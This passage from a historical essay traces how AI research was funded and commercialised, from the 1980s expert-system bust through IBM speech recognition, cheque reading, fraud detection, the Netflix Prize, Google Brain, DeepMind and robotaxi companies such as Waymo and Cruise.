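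The larger problem was that investors had expected far more. Tool suppliers earned about $105 million in 1989, including consulting. Senator puts investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985 alone, although that estimate may include money that large companies spent on their own systems. Gill mentions a $4 billion market forecast that proved about ten times too high. A market of a few hundred million dollars could have supported several healthy software companies, but was far too small for an industry that had hired and borrowed expecting billions.

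### Government money and the 1984 warning

Governments also spent heavily on AI in the 1980s, for reasons that had little to do with sales. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project to build computers that people could use more naturally, including by speaking or writing in ordinary language. Feigenbaum led a very successful campaign to present the project as an economic threat to the United States, and called for a national programme comparable to the space shuttle. The same general anxiety about computing led Britain to start the Alvey programme and the European Community to start ESPRIT.

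In the United States, DARPA (formerly ARPA) launched the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. It promised Congress direct military uses, with a self-driving land vehicle as one of the main tests. According to Haigh, DARPA assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were ready for large-scale use and needed only better hardware. The speech recognition work went well, but much of the rest was disappointing. DARPA gave up on the vehicle at the end of 1987, amid wider budget cuts, and moved its computing money towards fast numerical calculation.

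Cyc, the most ambitious rule-based project of the period, also benefited from government fears about Japan. Its first sponsor was an industrial consortium that Washington backed to compete with Japan. Douglas Lenat estimated that his team would need 2,000 person-years to write down an encyclopedia's worth of everyday knowledge, after which the program could learn the rest by reading. That made Cyc a threshold project, even though it used much the same paradigm as XCON. When the consortium began to break up in 1994, a private company took over Cyc and continued to develop and license it.

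It is hard to say how much of the boom depended on governments. Haigh calls it a government-funded bubble, but Cutter Information Corp. estimated that defence and other government agencies accounted for only 24% of the use of expert systems in 1989, behind manufacturing at 34%. Both could be right, because Cutter was measuring use after some of the suppliers most dependent on government had already shrunk. Research laboratories had been the main buyers of Lisp machines, and Cutter expected the armed forces, NASA and aerospace contractors to be among the few that kept buying them. A cut at DARPA would have hurt Symbolics and the universities much more than a company selling mainframe tools to insurers. Government money had also helped to produce private successes. McDermott wrote XCON with DEC's money, but in a programming language that DARPA had funded.

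At the 1984 conference session on "The Dark Ages of AI", Drew McDermott had described a worst case in which Strategic Computing collapsed within five years because its vehicles failed, the Fifth Generation went nowhere, every start-up failed and large companies lost interest. Nobody could then get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects. McDermott considered this unlikely, but Haigh thinks events followed it closely. The scenario was certainly accurate about the vehicles and the renaming. It was too pessimistic about companies, since several of the start-ups survived into the late 1990s and many customers kept their systems.

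His scenario also shows how government and private funding could fall together. A company deciding whether to build an expert system had no direct reason to care about a military vehicle, but managers who could not judge the technology themselves had to rely on its reputation, which DARPA's failures damaged. In early 1990 Cutter Information Corp. put the number of working expert systems at several hundred larger ones and several thousand smaller ones, but investors still lost interest in AI start-ups.

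### Why databases lasted

Relational databases, which store data in tables that users can combine to answer questions, began in a similar way to expert systems. Haigh points out that both started as bold ideas that many people thought impractical. Academic and industrial laboratories built impressive prototypes of each, start-ups with university ties sold them as general software, and both won their inventors Turing Awards, the highest honour in computing. The database companies prospered, and Oracle became one of the most successful businesses in the world.

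Haigh's explanation is that most companies could not build up the skills that expert systems required. They had bought software to automate expertise, but had to hire new experts to maintain it. Collecting the knowledge for an expert system could also take weeks of interviews with specialists. An empty database had little or none of this problem, because a company already had its orders and payroll on file, and clerks updated them in the course of normal work.

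Skilled people were scarce. At DEC, several groups competed for the few trained AI researchers, and Polit describes a training programme of fourteen weeks of classes followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. But a shortage normally eases after a few years if employers pay for training. McDermott found that DEC's new staff could make sensible changes to XCON after about three months of practice with its language. The shortage therefore explains slow growth in the mid-1980s better than decline in the 1990s, by which time far more people had taken an AI course.

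Cheaper general-purpose hardware explains even less of the collapse. It destroyed the market for Lisp machines, but it should have helped anyone selling rule-based software, because customers no longer needed a special computer to run it.

The technique's limits explain more. Senator lists several, including unreliable answers at the edges of a system's knowledge, a lack of common sense and an inability to learn. The inability to learn is especially important, because people had to enter every change in the world by hand for as long as the system was in use. Expert systems also tended to automate only a small part of a professional's job. Even a program that diagnosed patients perfectly would not have saved doctors much time, because they spend little of it on diagnosis. These limits reduced the earnings from each system and kept its costs high.

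The problems with expert systems don't explain why the market fell so suddenly, since researchers had known about most of them for years. The more likely cause is overpromising, because investors had paid for a market ten times larger than the one that appeared, and many withdrew once they noticed. If expectations had been modest, expert systems might have become a small and fairly dull branch of business software. This is more or less what happened to the technology itself. Oracle and other database companies added rule processing to their products, and in the 1990s programmers began to call the same basic idea "business logic".

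### What the bust did to research

Haigh's *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell sharply and reached its lowest point around 1999. It did not fully recover until the early 2010s. Research grants became harder to get, which left fewer places for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. But Haigh found no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left the field in large numbers.

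The fall in conference attendance probably exaggerates the damage to research. By 1984 the main American conference felt like a trade show, with start-ups and corporate AI groups looking for customers and staff, and many of these visitors would have stopped coming regardless of how research was going. Researchers also moved to newer meetings on subjects such as neural networks. But the decline continued long after the sales representatives would have left, and it fits the evidence on grants. Both funding and interest fell this time, whereas in the 1970s membership of the AI interest group grew through the supposed winter.

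Even at their height, the savings from expert systems did not automatically pay for research. DEC gave its group for developing new expert systems two years of funding, then expected it to support itself through contracts from other departments. Polit complained that this favoured quick projects over work that could have supported many later applications. DEC set up a central AI organisation in response. Most customers just bought a tool and had little reason to fund AI research.

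The bust also helped some researchers. Expert systems had dominated the field's textbooks and conferences, and Haigh argues that AI became more varied once people lost faith in them. Some researchers responded directly to the failure of expert systems by looking for ways to learn knowledge from data or reuse records of past cases, because acquiring it by hand was so expensive. A longer boom might well have delayed this work by keeping money and students in expert systems.

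The winter was not worldwide either. Haigh notes that publications and funding for AI rose steadily in South Korea in the late 1980s and early 1990s, though Korean researchers could read about the same failures as Americans. The technical limits of expert systems therefore can't fully explain why American funding fell, and much of the explanation must lie with the sponsors and investors who had paid for the American boom.

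## Statistical learning finds steady uses, 1976 to 2011

After the expert-system bust, the name "artificial intelligence" no longer helped anyone raise money. In Communications of the ACM, Thomas Haigh quotes Rodney Brooks, who later ran MIT's AI laboratory, as saying in 1991 that "nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more". Researchers had moved to narrower problems, such as transcribing speech or reading handwritten digits. Programs that learned from data did better than programs built from hand-written rules on several of these problems, and some of the learning programs earned money for years.

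These programs made many mistakes but were still worth paying for, either because the mistakes cost little or because the programs could pass uncertain cases to a person.

### Speech recognition at IBM

IBM started a speech recognition group in 1972 because it was worried about future computer sales. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalls a fear inside the company that computers would soon be fast enough for every purpose and customers would stop buying better ones. Somebody pointed out that speech recognition would need a great deal of computing power. The group could therefore be worth its cost without selling a speech product, since any new use for large computers would help IBM's main business.

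Fred Jelinek, an information theorist on leave from Cornell, took over the group that summer. Most speech programs of the time relied on hand-written rules or on matching sounds against stored templates. His group treated the problem as one of probability. Given a recording *A*, their program looked for the sequence of words *W* that maximised

P(*A* | *W*) × P(*W*)

The first factor is the probability that someone who says those words will produce that sound. The group estimated it from recordings of people reading known sentences. The second is the probability that anyone would say those words at all, which the group estimated from a large amount of text. The words "tea" and "tee" sound the same, so the first factor can't separate "a cup of tea" from "a cup of tee", but the second is higher for "a cup of tea" because that phrase is far more common in English.

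The group calculated P(*W*) by multiplying the probabilities of each word given the two words before it. Many valid three-word sequences never appeared in the text used for counting, and giving them a probability of zero would have made the program reject them however clearly someone spoke. The group therefore took a weighted average of three frequencies: how often the word follows the previous two words, how often it follows the previous one, and how often it occurs overall. One of the group's linguists had offered to "make a little grammar" of English instead, but never did.

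This approach needed far more text than was easy to find in the 1970s. Haigh reports that the best source was about 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself in antitrust cases.

By 1984 the group had a system called Tangora with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Each user had to train it on their own voice and pause between words. Jelinek says it ran in essentially real time on special processors, whereas Haigh says a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. They may be describing different versions. On either account, IBM had paid for twelve years of research and still had nothing an ordinary office could use.

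Jelinek's group also depended on IBM because other researchers had a low opinion of its methods. In 1988 the group submitted its first results on statistical translation between French and English to a leading conference, and the anonymous reviewer rejected the paper, writing that "the crude force of computers is not science". IBM did not classify the group's work as AI.

### Scores that funders could follow

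Outside IBM, speech research had a bad reputation, for which John Pierce of Bell Labs was partly responsible. Pierce, who had chaired the ALPAC committee on machine translation, published a letter on speech recognition in 1969 that was much ruder than the committee's report. Liberman's obituary *Fred Jelinek* quotes it at length. Pierce compared the field's attraction for funders to that of schemes for extracting gold from the sea, and observed that nobody attracts careless money by offering to cut the cost of soap by 10%. His more serious complaint was that the work "has been an experience, not an experiment", because researchers built elaborate systems that failed for obscure reasons and nobody learned anything.

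Liberman thinks the letter did even more damage than the ALPAC report, and that most American companies and academics then stuck to very limited speech problems or left the field. This is probably too strong, since ARPA began its large speech programme only two years later. But Pierce had identified a real problem, and Jelinek's group had a way round it. They tested every change on the same recordings and calculated the score automatically, so they learned something even from ideas that failed.

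When Charles Wayne started a new speech programme at DARPA in 1986, he applied the same discipline to competing laboratories. Liberman calls this the common task method. The funder gives every group the same training material, such as recordings with correct transcripts, and each group builds a system. A neutral judge then gives the groups new recordings without transcripts and scores all the results by one formula, such as the percentage of words that are wrong. DARPA's judge was usually the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government measurement laboratory with no speech product to promote. The recordings have to be new because a system could otherwise get a perfect score by memorising the answers, although developers have since found subtler ways to game benchmarks.

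Harpy also had to meet numerical targets, but they were set for a single system due after five years. Once a project has passed its final test, its sponsor has no particular reason to fund another round. Repeated scores on a fixed task are more useful to a sponsor deciding whether to continue, because they show how fast a field is improving.

Suppose a speech recogniser gets 40% of words wrong, and researchers reduce its errors by a tenth every year. After one year the error rate is 36%, a difference no customer would care about. After ten years it is 14%, and after twenty it is about 5%. A funder who looked only for products might see nothing worth having for the first decade, but one who looked at error rates would see progress every year. Researchers could now show sponsors improvements as small as Pierce's 10% saving on soap.

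According to Liberman, DARPA at first wanted the tests mainly to convince sceptics that the money was not going to charlatans. Many researchers complained that the frequent tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten. But the shared tasks made it easier for new groups to join and showed gradual progress, which justified stable funding for decades even though no major product had appeared. DARPA later used the method for translation, summarising and searching text, and many other problems.

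Liberman took part in much of this work, so he isn't a neutral witness. DARPA also had military reasons to want speech and translation software, and would perhaps have kept paying without such regular tests. Even so, DARPA now kept funding speech systems that were still far from solving the general problem, whereas in the 1970s it had let speech funding lapse after a project that met its targets.

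The method also required a large supply of shared data. In 1987 Jelinek visited DARPA to ask for a national collection of text. He thought IBM was the wrong place to keep it because owners of text would charge such a rich company too much. His request led to the Linguistic Data Consortium. *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing*, by Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, dates its founding to 1992 and says that limited access to data had been holding back research.

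Dictation software for ordinary personal computers became usable for continuous speech by the end of the 1990s. The best-known product, Dragon NaturallySpeaking, came from veterans of the teams at IBM and Carnegie Mellon. A person dictating a letter can see the mistakes on the screen and fix them, so the software could be useful long before it was as good as a typist. But it arrived about 25 years after Jelinek joined IBM, so its sales can't explain why speech research survived until then. IBM's interest in selling computers and DARPA's steady funding explain that much better.

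### A cheque reader that can refuse to answer

Cheque reading brought in money sooner. In the mid-1980s, Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, began training neural networks on handwritten digits from the US Postal Service. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by adjustable weights, and training changes the weights to reduce its errors on a set of examples. Yann LeCun and his colleagues later built a neural network into a machine that read the amount on a cheque.

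The machine first looked for places on the cheque where the amount might be. It cut the ink there into pieces in several ways, and the network scored how well each piece matched each possible character. The machine then chose the best-scoring string of characters that formed a valid amount. If the alternatives scored too close to it, the machine rejected the cheque, and a clerk typed in the amount.

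A cheque-reading machine became worth buying for banks once it read half of all cheques correctly and misread no more than 1%. The Bell Labs machine was one of the first to reach that level. It read 82% of 646 machine-printed business cheques correctly, rejected 17% and misread 1%. An earlier system had read 68% of the same cheques correctly with the same error rate.

A hypothetical bank illustrates the value of these differences. It handles 100,000 cheques a day. A clerk takes 9 seconds to type in an amount, and finding and correcting an error takes 3 minutes. The example ignores the price of the machine and the clerks' own mistakes.

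| | Read correctly | Sent to a clerk | Wrong | Hours typing | Hours correcting | Hours saved per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | – | 100% | – | 250 | – | – |
| Minimum worth buying | 50% | 49% | 1% | 122.5 | 50 | 77.5 |
| Earlier system | 68% | 31% | 1% | 77.5 | 50 | 122.5 |
| Bell Labs machine | 82% | 17% | 1% | 42.5 | 50 | 157.5 |

The payoff is graded, since every extra 1% of cheques that the machine can read without adding errors saves another two and a half hours a day. But the machine must be able to leave doubtful cheques to clerks. If it had to read every cheque and got half of the 17,000 doubtful ones wrong, correcting those errors would take 425 hours, while clerks could type in every amount by hand in 250. Since correcting an error takes 20 times as long as typing in an amount, the bank should accept a reading only if the chance that it is wrong is below one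 in 20. A machine that is unreliable overall can still save money if it is good at flagging its doubtful answers.

Digit-recognition systems were also much easier to maintain than XCON, because the way people write digits changes little from year to year.

NCR, which made equipment for banks, added the technology to its cheque-reading machines in 1996, and they were soon reading millions of cheques a day. AT&T, which then owned both Bell Labs and NCR, announced that it was splitting up on the day LeCun was celebrating the launch. LeCun said in MIT Technology Review's *Teaching machines to understand us* that the project "kind of disappeared on the day of its biggest success". The product kept working, but its earnings no longer gave anyone a strong reason to keep the research team together.

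### Card fraud and the value of a cheap phone call

Banks also used neural networks to look for stolen credit cards, a task in which a program could be useful even if most of its warnings were wrong. American Banker's *Neural network proves potent ally in war against credit card fraud* describes the results at Mellon Bank in 1993. Mellon's old system used fixed rules, such as flagging any account with more than four transactions in a day. It flagged up to 1,000 transactions a day, and investigators made about 150 phone calls to cardholders but found only one fraud a week. Seven months after the bank installed a neural network from the company Nestor, the network was flagging about 400 accounts and finding four frauds a day.

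The new system was useful even though only about one in 100 of its warnings was correct, because a wrong warning took only a few minutes of an investigator's time or a phone call, while a missed fraud could cost the bank a lot of money. Investigators had been making roughly 1,000 calls for each fraud they found, and the system reduced that to 30. Mellon expected its losses for the year to fall by 40%. The improvement was partly due to how bad the old rules were, and some of the fall in losses might have happened anyway, but the bank had good reason to keep paying for the system.

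The most successful supplier was HNC, a San Diego company that began in 1986 with government contracts. It designed some of its early networks to detect tanks hidden among boulders and trees. In a webcast that Fair, Isaac (2002) filed with regulators, HNC's management recalled that the founders had started with about $500,000 and looked for commercial uses. In 1992 they "stumbled upon" card fraud and built a product, Falcon. The Los Angeles Times' *Weapons Technology Aids in War Against Credit Card Fraud* gives 1995 as the launch date, but American Banker was already describing customers' results in 1993.

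Falcon cost a bank between $250,000 and $2 million, and HNC and some of its users said it typically paid for itself within a year. In 1993 it monitored about 25 million accounts. By the late 1990s, according to American Banker's *Card Briefs*, 16 of the world's 25 largest card issuers used it. BenefitsPRO's *Major vendor now bids to throw neural net over money launderers* (2001) reports that HNC's products helped screen 85% of all US credit card transactions. In 2002 the company said Falcon covered more than 400 million cards.

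Unlike the expert-system suppliers, HNC didn't have to start nearly from scratch with every customer. It trained a general model on fraud data from all its clients, so each new bank supplied examples that could improve the product for the others. It combined this model with one of each cardholder's habits. When thieves changed their methods, HNC could retrain the model on recent cases instead of interviewing specialists.

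These economics supported a solid company. In the second quarter of 2002, HNC Software (2002) reported revenue of $57.2 million and spent $13.5 million, almost a quarter of that, on research and development. At that rate, its yearly revenue would be about twice what all suppliers of expert-system tools earned in the United States in 1989, unadjusted for inflation. HNC also sold products besides Falcon, so not all of its revenue came from fraud detection. The credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac agreed to buy HNC that spring for about $810 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Fair, Isaac Acquires HNC Software* (2002).

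### Spam, search and advertising

The internet created more tasks of this kind. A spam filter sometimes hides a real message, but the user can move it out of the junk folder, which gives the filter another example to learn from. A search engine shows several results at once, and a user who finds a good one hardly notices the bad ones.

Advertising programs can be wrong even more often and still be useful. Suppose advertisers pay for each click, and 1% of the people who see an advertisement click on it. If a better program raises that to 1.1%, revenue rises by 10%, although almost 99% of people still ignore the advertisement. In *Big & Personal*, a paper about recommendations at Netflix, Amatriain calls the general method "learning to rank" and describes it as central to search engines and targeted advertising. The program uses past examples of what people did and didn't want to learn how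 much weight to give each piece of evidence. For a company with many millions of users, even a tiny improvement could pay a researcher's salary.

### The Netflix Prize

Netflix turned its own ranking problem into a common task. In October 2006, when it still rented out DVDs by post, it released a large set of customers' film ratings and offered $1 million to anyone who could predict further ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. Accuracy was measured by root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and real ratings. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012) gives Cinematch's error on the deciding test as 0.9525 stars, so the winner had to reduce it to 0.8572. More than 50,000 people took part.

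According to Caltech's *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, a public leaderboard ranked teams on one set of hidden ratings, but a second set would decide the prize, and only Netflix knew the teams' scores on it. This made it harder to win by repeatedly adjusting a system to improve its public score.

After a year, the leading team had improved on Cinematch by 8.43% with a combination of 107 algorithms, which had taken more than 2,000 hours of work. Amatriain, who worked at Netflix, says the company looked at the two best. One, matrix factorisation, describes each film and each customer by a short list of numbers and predicts a high rating when the two lists match. The other, a restricted Boltzmann machine, is a type of neural network. A simple blend of the two had an error of 0.88, about 7.5% lower than Cinematch's, which was about nine-tenths of the improvement from all 107. Netflix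 adapted the two algorithms to handle more than 5 billion ratings, instead of the contest's 100 million, and put them into its product.

Two years later, in July 2009, a team won the main Netflix prize by combining hundreds of models, with an error of 0.8567. Netflix tested some of the new methods and decided that the extra accuracy didn't justify the engineering work. It never used the final combination, but it had already adopted two methods from the competition.

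By then Netflix was also moving from DVDs to streaming. When it posted discs to customers, a star rating was its main evidence that someone had watched a film. Once it streamed films, it could see what people played, searched for and abandoned, and predicting stars became a much smaller part of its business. The predictions probably couldn't have become much more accurate either. People give inconsistent ratings, which limits how well any program can predict them, and Amatriain notes that this limit was fairly close to the prize threshold.

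The contest therefore produced useful research at a low price, but contestants kept improving their scores after the gains had stopped being worth much to Netflix. Other companies benefited without paying for the prize. In IEEE Spectrum's *Million Dollar Netflix Prize Won*, an internet radio company's chief technology officer said it had taken some of the contestants' ideas for its own system.

### Neural networks before 2012

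Neural-network research was not well funded, despite Falcon, the NCR machines and Netflix. Haigh writes that it attracted a flurry of interest in the mid-1990s but stayed marginal until the 2010s, and that its revival happened largely outside the leading AI departments. Ilya Sutskever, later a co-founder of OpenAI, was a student in Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory in Toronto in the early 2000s. He told Toronto Life that there were about ten students, that research jobs and funding were scarce, and that industry offers were even scarcer.

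Hinton had moved to Canada in 1987, partly because he objected to American computer scientists' work on missile defence. His funding came from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which governments and private donors support, and from NSERC, Canada's public research council for science and engineering. *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024) describes another CIFAR programme, which Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed in 2004. Its aims were to work out how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and to build machines that could learn in similar ways. Hinton led it for ten years. Early members included LeCun and Ruslan Salakhutdinov, who had helped adapt the restricted Boltzmann machine for the Netflix contest. The programme's first summer school, in 2005, had 28 participants.

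Hinton told Robinson in *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton* that this support had been far more useful for AI than funding "aimed at short-term industrial relevance". After winning the Nobel Prize, he said that all of these advances came from basic research driven by curiosity, according to the University of Toronto's *In his words*.

Hinton's claim is too strong if it covers the whole history of neural networks. Bell Labs had paid LeCun to develop convolutional networks, which detect the same small patterns across an entire image, and Bengio had worked on the cheque reader there. Hinton and CIFAR also stand to gain from this account, and funders rarely publicise long-term grants that failed. But it is hard to see who else would have funded Hinton's group in the early 2000s, when companies showed little interest in hiring its members.

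Companies that already used neural networks had little reason to fund that kind of work. HNC could improve Falcon by collecting more fraud data, without knowing how the brain learns. A perfect cheque reader would save the invented bank at most another 92.5 hours a day, too little to justify the cost of developing a general theory of vision. Each of these businesses paid to improve its own product until further accuracy cost more than it was worth. Research on more general methods could have benefited all of them, but no single company would have received enough of the gains to justify paying for it. This research survived partly because it was cheap. Hinton's group needed salaries, student stipends and fairly ordinary computers, which a research council could fund for decades without expecting a product.

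## Deep learning and driverless cars inside profitable companies, 2009 to 2026

A bank that bought a cheque reader had little reason to pay for research on vision in general. Google had much more reason, because a single advance in machine learning could improve its search engine, phone operating system, translation service and video site. Its advertising profits were also large enough to pay for research that didn't improve any of its products.

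Two projects at Google X, the company's laboratory for speculative research, differed in how soon they produced something Google could use or sell. Google Brain started there in 2011 and trained large neural networks, which Google soon used in products with hundreds of millions of users. The driverless-car project, which started in 2009 and later became Waymo, had almost nothing to sell until a car could travel without a driver.

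### Deep learning reaches products

Deep learning means training neural networks that have many layers of units. Its best-known early success came in autumn 2012 at ImageNet, a yearly competition in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Each program had five guesses per photograph, and missing with all five counted as an error. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a network with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. Their network was similar to LeCun's cheque-reading network but much larger. They trained it on over a million labelled photographs, using two graphics cards made for video games.

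Programs had already beaten people at narrow recognition tasks. Markoff (2012) reported in the New York Times that a Swiss program had identified 99.46% of a set of German traffic signs, while people averaged 98.84%. Success on ImageNet was harder to dismiss as narrow because its categories ranged from dog breeds to furniture. The winners had also relied mostly on more data and computing power, while their rivals used image features that researchers had designed by hand. This suggested that adding more data and computing power would keep improving the results, and by 2013 the best error rate had fallen to 11.7%, according to eWeek's *Google Exec Outlines Advances in Deep Learning*.

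Google's speech team was already using neural networks before this result. In *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning* (August 2012), Vanhoucke announced that the latest Android phones used a neural network to recognise speech, which cut errors by over 20%. He described the previous two decades of neural-network speech research as a dry spell. The network took over the part of Jelinek's formula that links words to sounds. The industry had used the same standard method for that part for 30 years, according to *Google voice search* (Sak, Senior and colleagues, 2015). By January 2017, Google's speech recognition errors had fallen by more than 30% since 2012, according to VentureBeat (2017).

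Translation improved even more. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports about 60% fewer errors than the company's previous system on several popular language pairs, as judged by people comparing translations side by side. The test used isolated, simple sentences, so the gain on long documents was probably smaller.

All these figures come from Google, but they compare each new system with the one Google was already using, which is the comparison that mattered commercially. A new translation network only had to beat the existing software, not match a professional translator, for users to benefit as soon as Google switched over. Each later improvement could reach them the same way.

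### What Brain was worth to Google

In 2015 Astro Teller, the head of Google X, told the New York Times that Brain was producing value for Google "comparable to the total costs of Google X", according to 9to5Google. Brain had already moved out of X. Barrie noted in *CRITICS BE DAMNED* that none of X's most famous projects had made money. Google had put its Glass headset on hold as a consumer product, and its driverless cars were still years from production.

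The total included the cars and all the failures, so if Teller was right, Brain must have been worth several times what Google spent on it. But he gave no figures, and he was defending his laboratory at a time when investors worried that it was a distraction. Google also gave away speech recognition and translation, so to value them, someone in the company couldn't just count revenue and had to estimate how much less people would have used its services with the old software. Estimating value is fairly easy for advertising, because Google can run an old and a new program on different groups of users and compare the revenue, but it is much harder for better voice search.

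The claim is still plausible. In a company with $100 billion in yearly revenue, a method that raises revenue by 0.5 per cent adds $500 million a year. But Google could have paid for both Brain and the car project from advertising even if Brain had produced nothing, so it doesn't follow that Brain kept the car project going. Teller's statement does establish that within about four years Google's managers had a success they could cite when asked why the company paid for speculative research.

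### DeepMind's losses

DeepMind, a London laboratory that aimed to build general-purpose intelligence, had a much weaker commercial case. Google bought it in 2014 for £400 million. DeepMind sold nothing to the public, and its revenue came mostly from other companies owned by Alphabet, which became Google's parent company in 2015.

| Year | Revenue (£ million) | Profit or loss (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
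| 2017 | 54 | −302 |
| 2018 | 103 | −470 |
| 2019 | 266 | −477 |
| 2020 | 826 | 44 |
| 2023 | 1,527 | 113 |
| 2024 | 1,325 | 174 |

The figures for 2017 and 2018 are from Lanxon (2019), *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million*. The 2019 figures are from Bloomberg's *Google's DeepMind AI Research Costs Stretch Into the Billions* (2020), which also reports that another Alphabet company waived repayment of a £1.1 billion loan to DeepMind in 2019. The waiver covered most of the £1.25 billion DeepMind had lost since the start of 2017.

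DeepMind became profitable because its sister companies paid it more for research. Its revenue more than tripled in 2020 while its expenses rose by only £63 million, according to TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable—and more enmeshed in Google's business* (2021). DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 still describes all of its revenue as payments from within the group. Some of the work clearly helped Google, for example by reducing the energy its data centres used and improving travel times on Google Maps. But no outside buyer ever set a price for it, so the early losses and later profits are both poor evidence of whether the work paid off commercially.

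Alphabet could easily afford DeepMind's losses. In *DeepMind's Losses and the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of deep learning, argued that $500 million a year was not a huge bet for a company with $100 billion in revenue that depended on AI for search and advertising. He doubted DeepMind's scientific direction far more than Alphabet's ability to pay.

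### Why a company would pay for open-ended research

Google also gave Brain's researchers a lot of freedom. Dean (2017) wrote in *The Google Brain Team's Approach to Research* that they set their own agendas and that many worked on advancing the field rather than on products. Companies rarely pay for such research, because competitors can read the published results and hire the people who produced them.

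Modern Descartes' *Why did Google Brain exist?* (2023), by a researcher Google had just laid off, gives several reasons. Famous scientists made it easier to hire the thousands of less famous engineers Google needed for its products. The scientists were also available if a competitor did something unexpected. Some open-ended projects had also proved very valuable, including the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

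The essay's most interesting explanation is that Google could gain from giving research away. When Google Brain published a method and outsiders improved it, Google was unusually well placed to profit, because few companies could put a better language system in front of a billion people. This only works while competitors have less reach. Once Microsoft allied with OpenAI, a second giant company could use the same ideas, and helping the whole field became much less attractive to Google.

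The author had worked on machine learning for smell, which the essay partly attributes to a search for prestige. Under pressure from ChatGPT and a weaker economy, Google laid off the author in January 2023 and merged Brain with DeepMind in April. Advertising profit had protected open-ended research from the need to earn money, but that protection weakened when the company felt threatened.

### Why a driverless car has to be nearly faultless

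Driverless taxis have a threshold payoff, because they save no wages while someone still has to watch the road. Google hoped at first to avoid the threshold by selling a car that drove itself on highways and relied on its owner to take over in difficult situations. Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017) reports that the company saw this as a quick way to get to market. In 2013 it lent such cars to employees and filmed the employees putting on makeup, playing with their phones and, in at least one case, falling asleep, at speeds of up to 56 miles per hour. A couple of days after the employee fell asleep, Google decided to work only on cars that never needed a passenger's help.

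The same weakness caused little trouble in the cheque reader, because a doubtful cheque can wait for a clerk. But if a passenger needs five seconds to look up and understand what is happening, a car going 56 miles per hour travels 125 metres in that time.

Better software may not solve this. DSHR's Blog's *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* (2026) describes a hypothetical car that needs help only once in 15,000 miles, which for most people is less than once a year. Its owner would get almost no driving practice, but would have to take over in the situations the computer couldn't handle. According to the post, the problem therefore gets worse as the technology improves. Each emergency does become more dangerous, but the total risk may still fall. If emergencies become ten times rarer and people become three times worse at handling them, accidents of this kind fall by 70%. But because drivers get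 worse with less practice, a manufacturer can't count on them to handle what the software can't.

Waymo's solution was to have a car that doesn't know what to do look for a safe place to pull over and ask a remote worker for advice. According to the blog, about 70 of these workers are on duty for a fleet of roughly 2,000 cars, so Waymo still saves most of what it would pay drivers. Waymo also chooses where its cars go. The owner of a private car wants to drive anywhere, but a taxi service can start in one well-mapped suburb of Phoenix and refuse every other trip. Waymo's cars still had to drive almost faultlessly somewhere before the company could earn anything, and it took until 2020 to open a fully driverless service to the public. After that, each new city could bring in more money.

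### Argo AI, Cruise and Waymo

Few other companies found backers who would wait that long. Ford and Volkswagen funded Argo AI, which was founded in late 2016 and had more than 2,000 employees. In October 2022 Ford decided to stop funding it, Volkswagen followed, and Argo closed. *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI* (Naughton and Raymunt, 2022) reports that Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford expected to wait more than five years for a return and to spend billions more before then. Argo had been considering a stock market listing 18 months earlier, but could no longer find new investors.

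On the *F Q3 2022 Earnings Call* (2022), Ford's management repeated its belief in driverless cars, but cited an estimate that the industry had spent more than $100 billion without anyone finding a profitable business model at scale. Jim Farley, the chief executive, added that Ford wouldn't necessarily have to create the technology itself. A car manufacturer has less reason to pay for the research if it can buy a finished system later.

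General Motors (GM), which had backed Cruise since 2016, kept funding it for two more years. Cruise ran a robotaxi service in San Francisco until 2023, when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* (2024) reports that Cruise had operating losses of more than $10 billion and revenue of less than $500 million. It cites filings that put GM's investment at $2.4 billion, but Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024) puts it at more than $10 billion.

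In December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding robotaxis and expected to save over $1 billion a year (GM, 2024). It blamed the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market. Waymo, the field's first clear commercial success, was growing quickly by then, which gave GM a reason to leave.

Waymo's weekly paid rides rose from 50,000 in May 2024 to 500,000 in the spring of 2026. It raised $5.6 billion in 2024, according to Travolution's *Waymo raises $16 billion to deploy its autonomous taxis* (2026), and another $16 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $126 billion. Waymo wrote "We are no longer proving a concept" in its announcement of the second round, *Accelerating our global growth* (2026).

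Revenue was still small by comparison. Sacra (2026), a research firm, estimates that Waymo was taking in $284 million a year in revenue at the end of 2025, when it provided about 450,000 rides a week. That is about $12 a ride, which seems low for an American taxi, so actual revenue may well be higher. In November 2026 Sacra estimated that Waymo had about 4,000 cars and provided more than 500,000 rides a week. Waymo had hoped to reach a million a week by the end of the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026).

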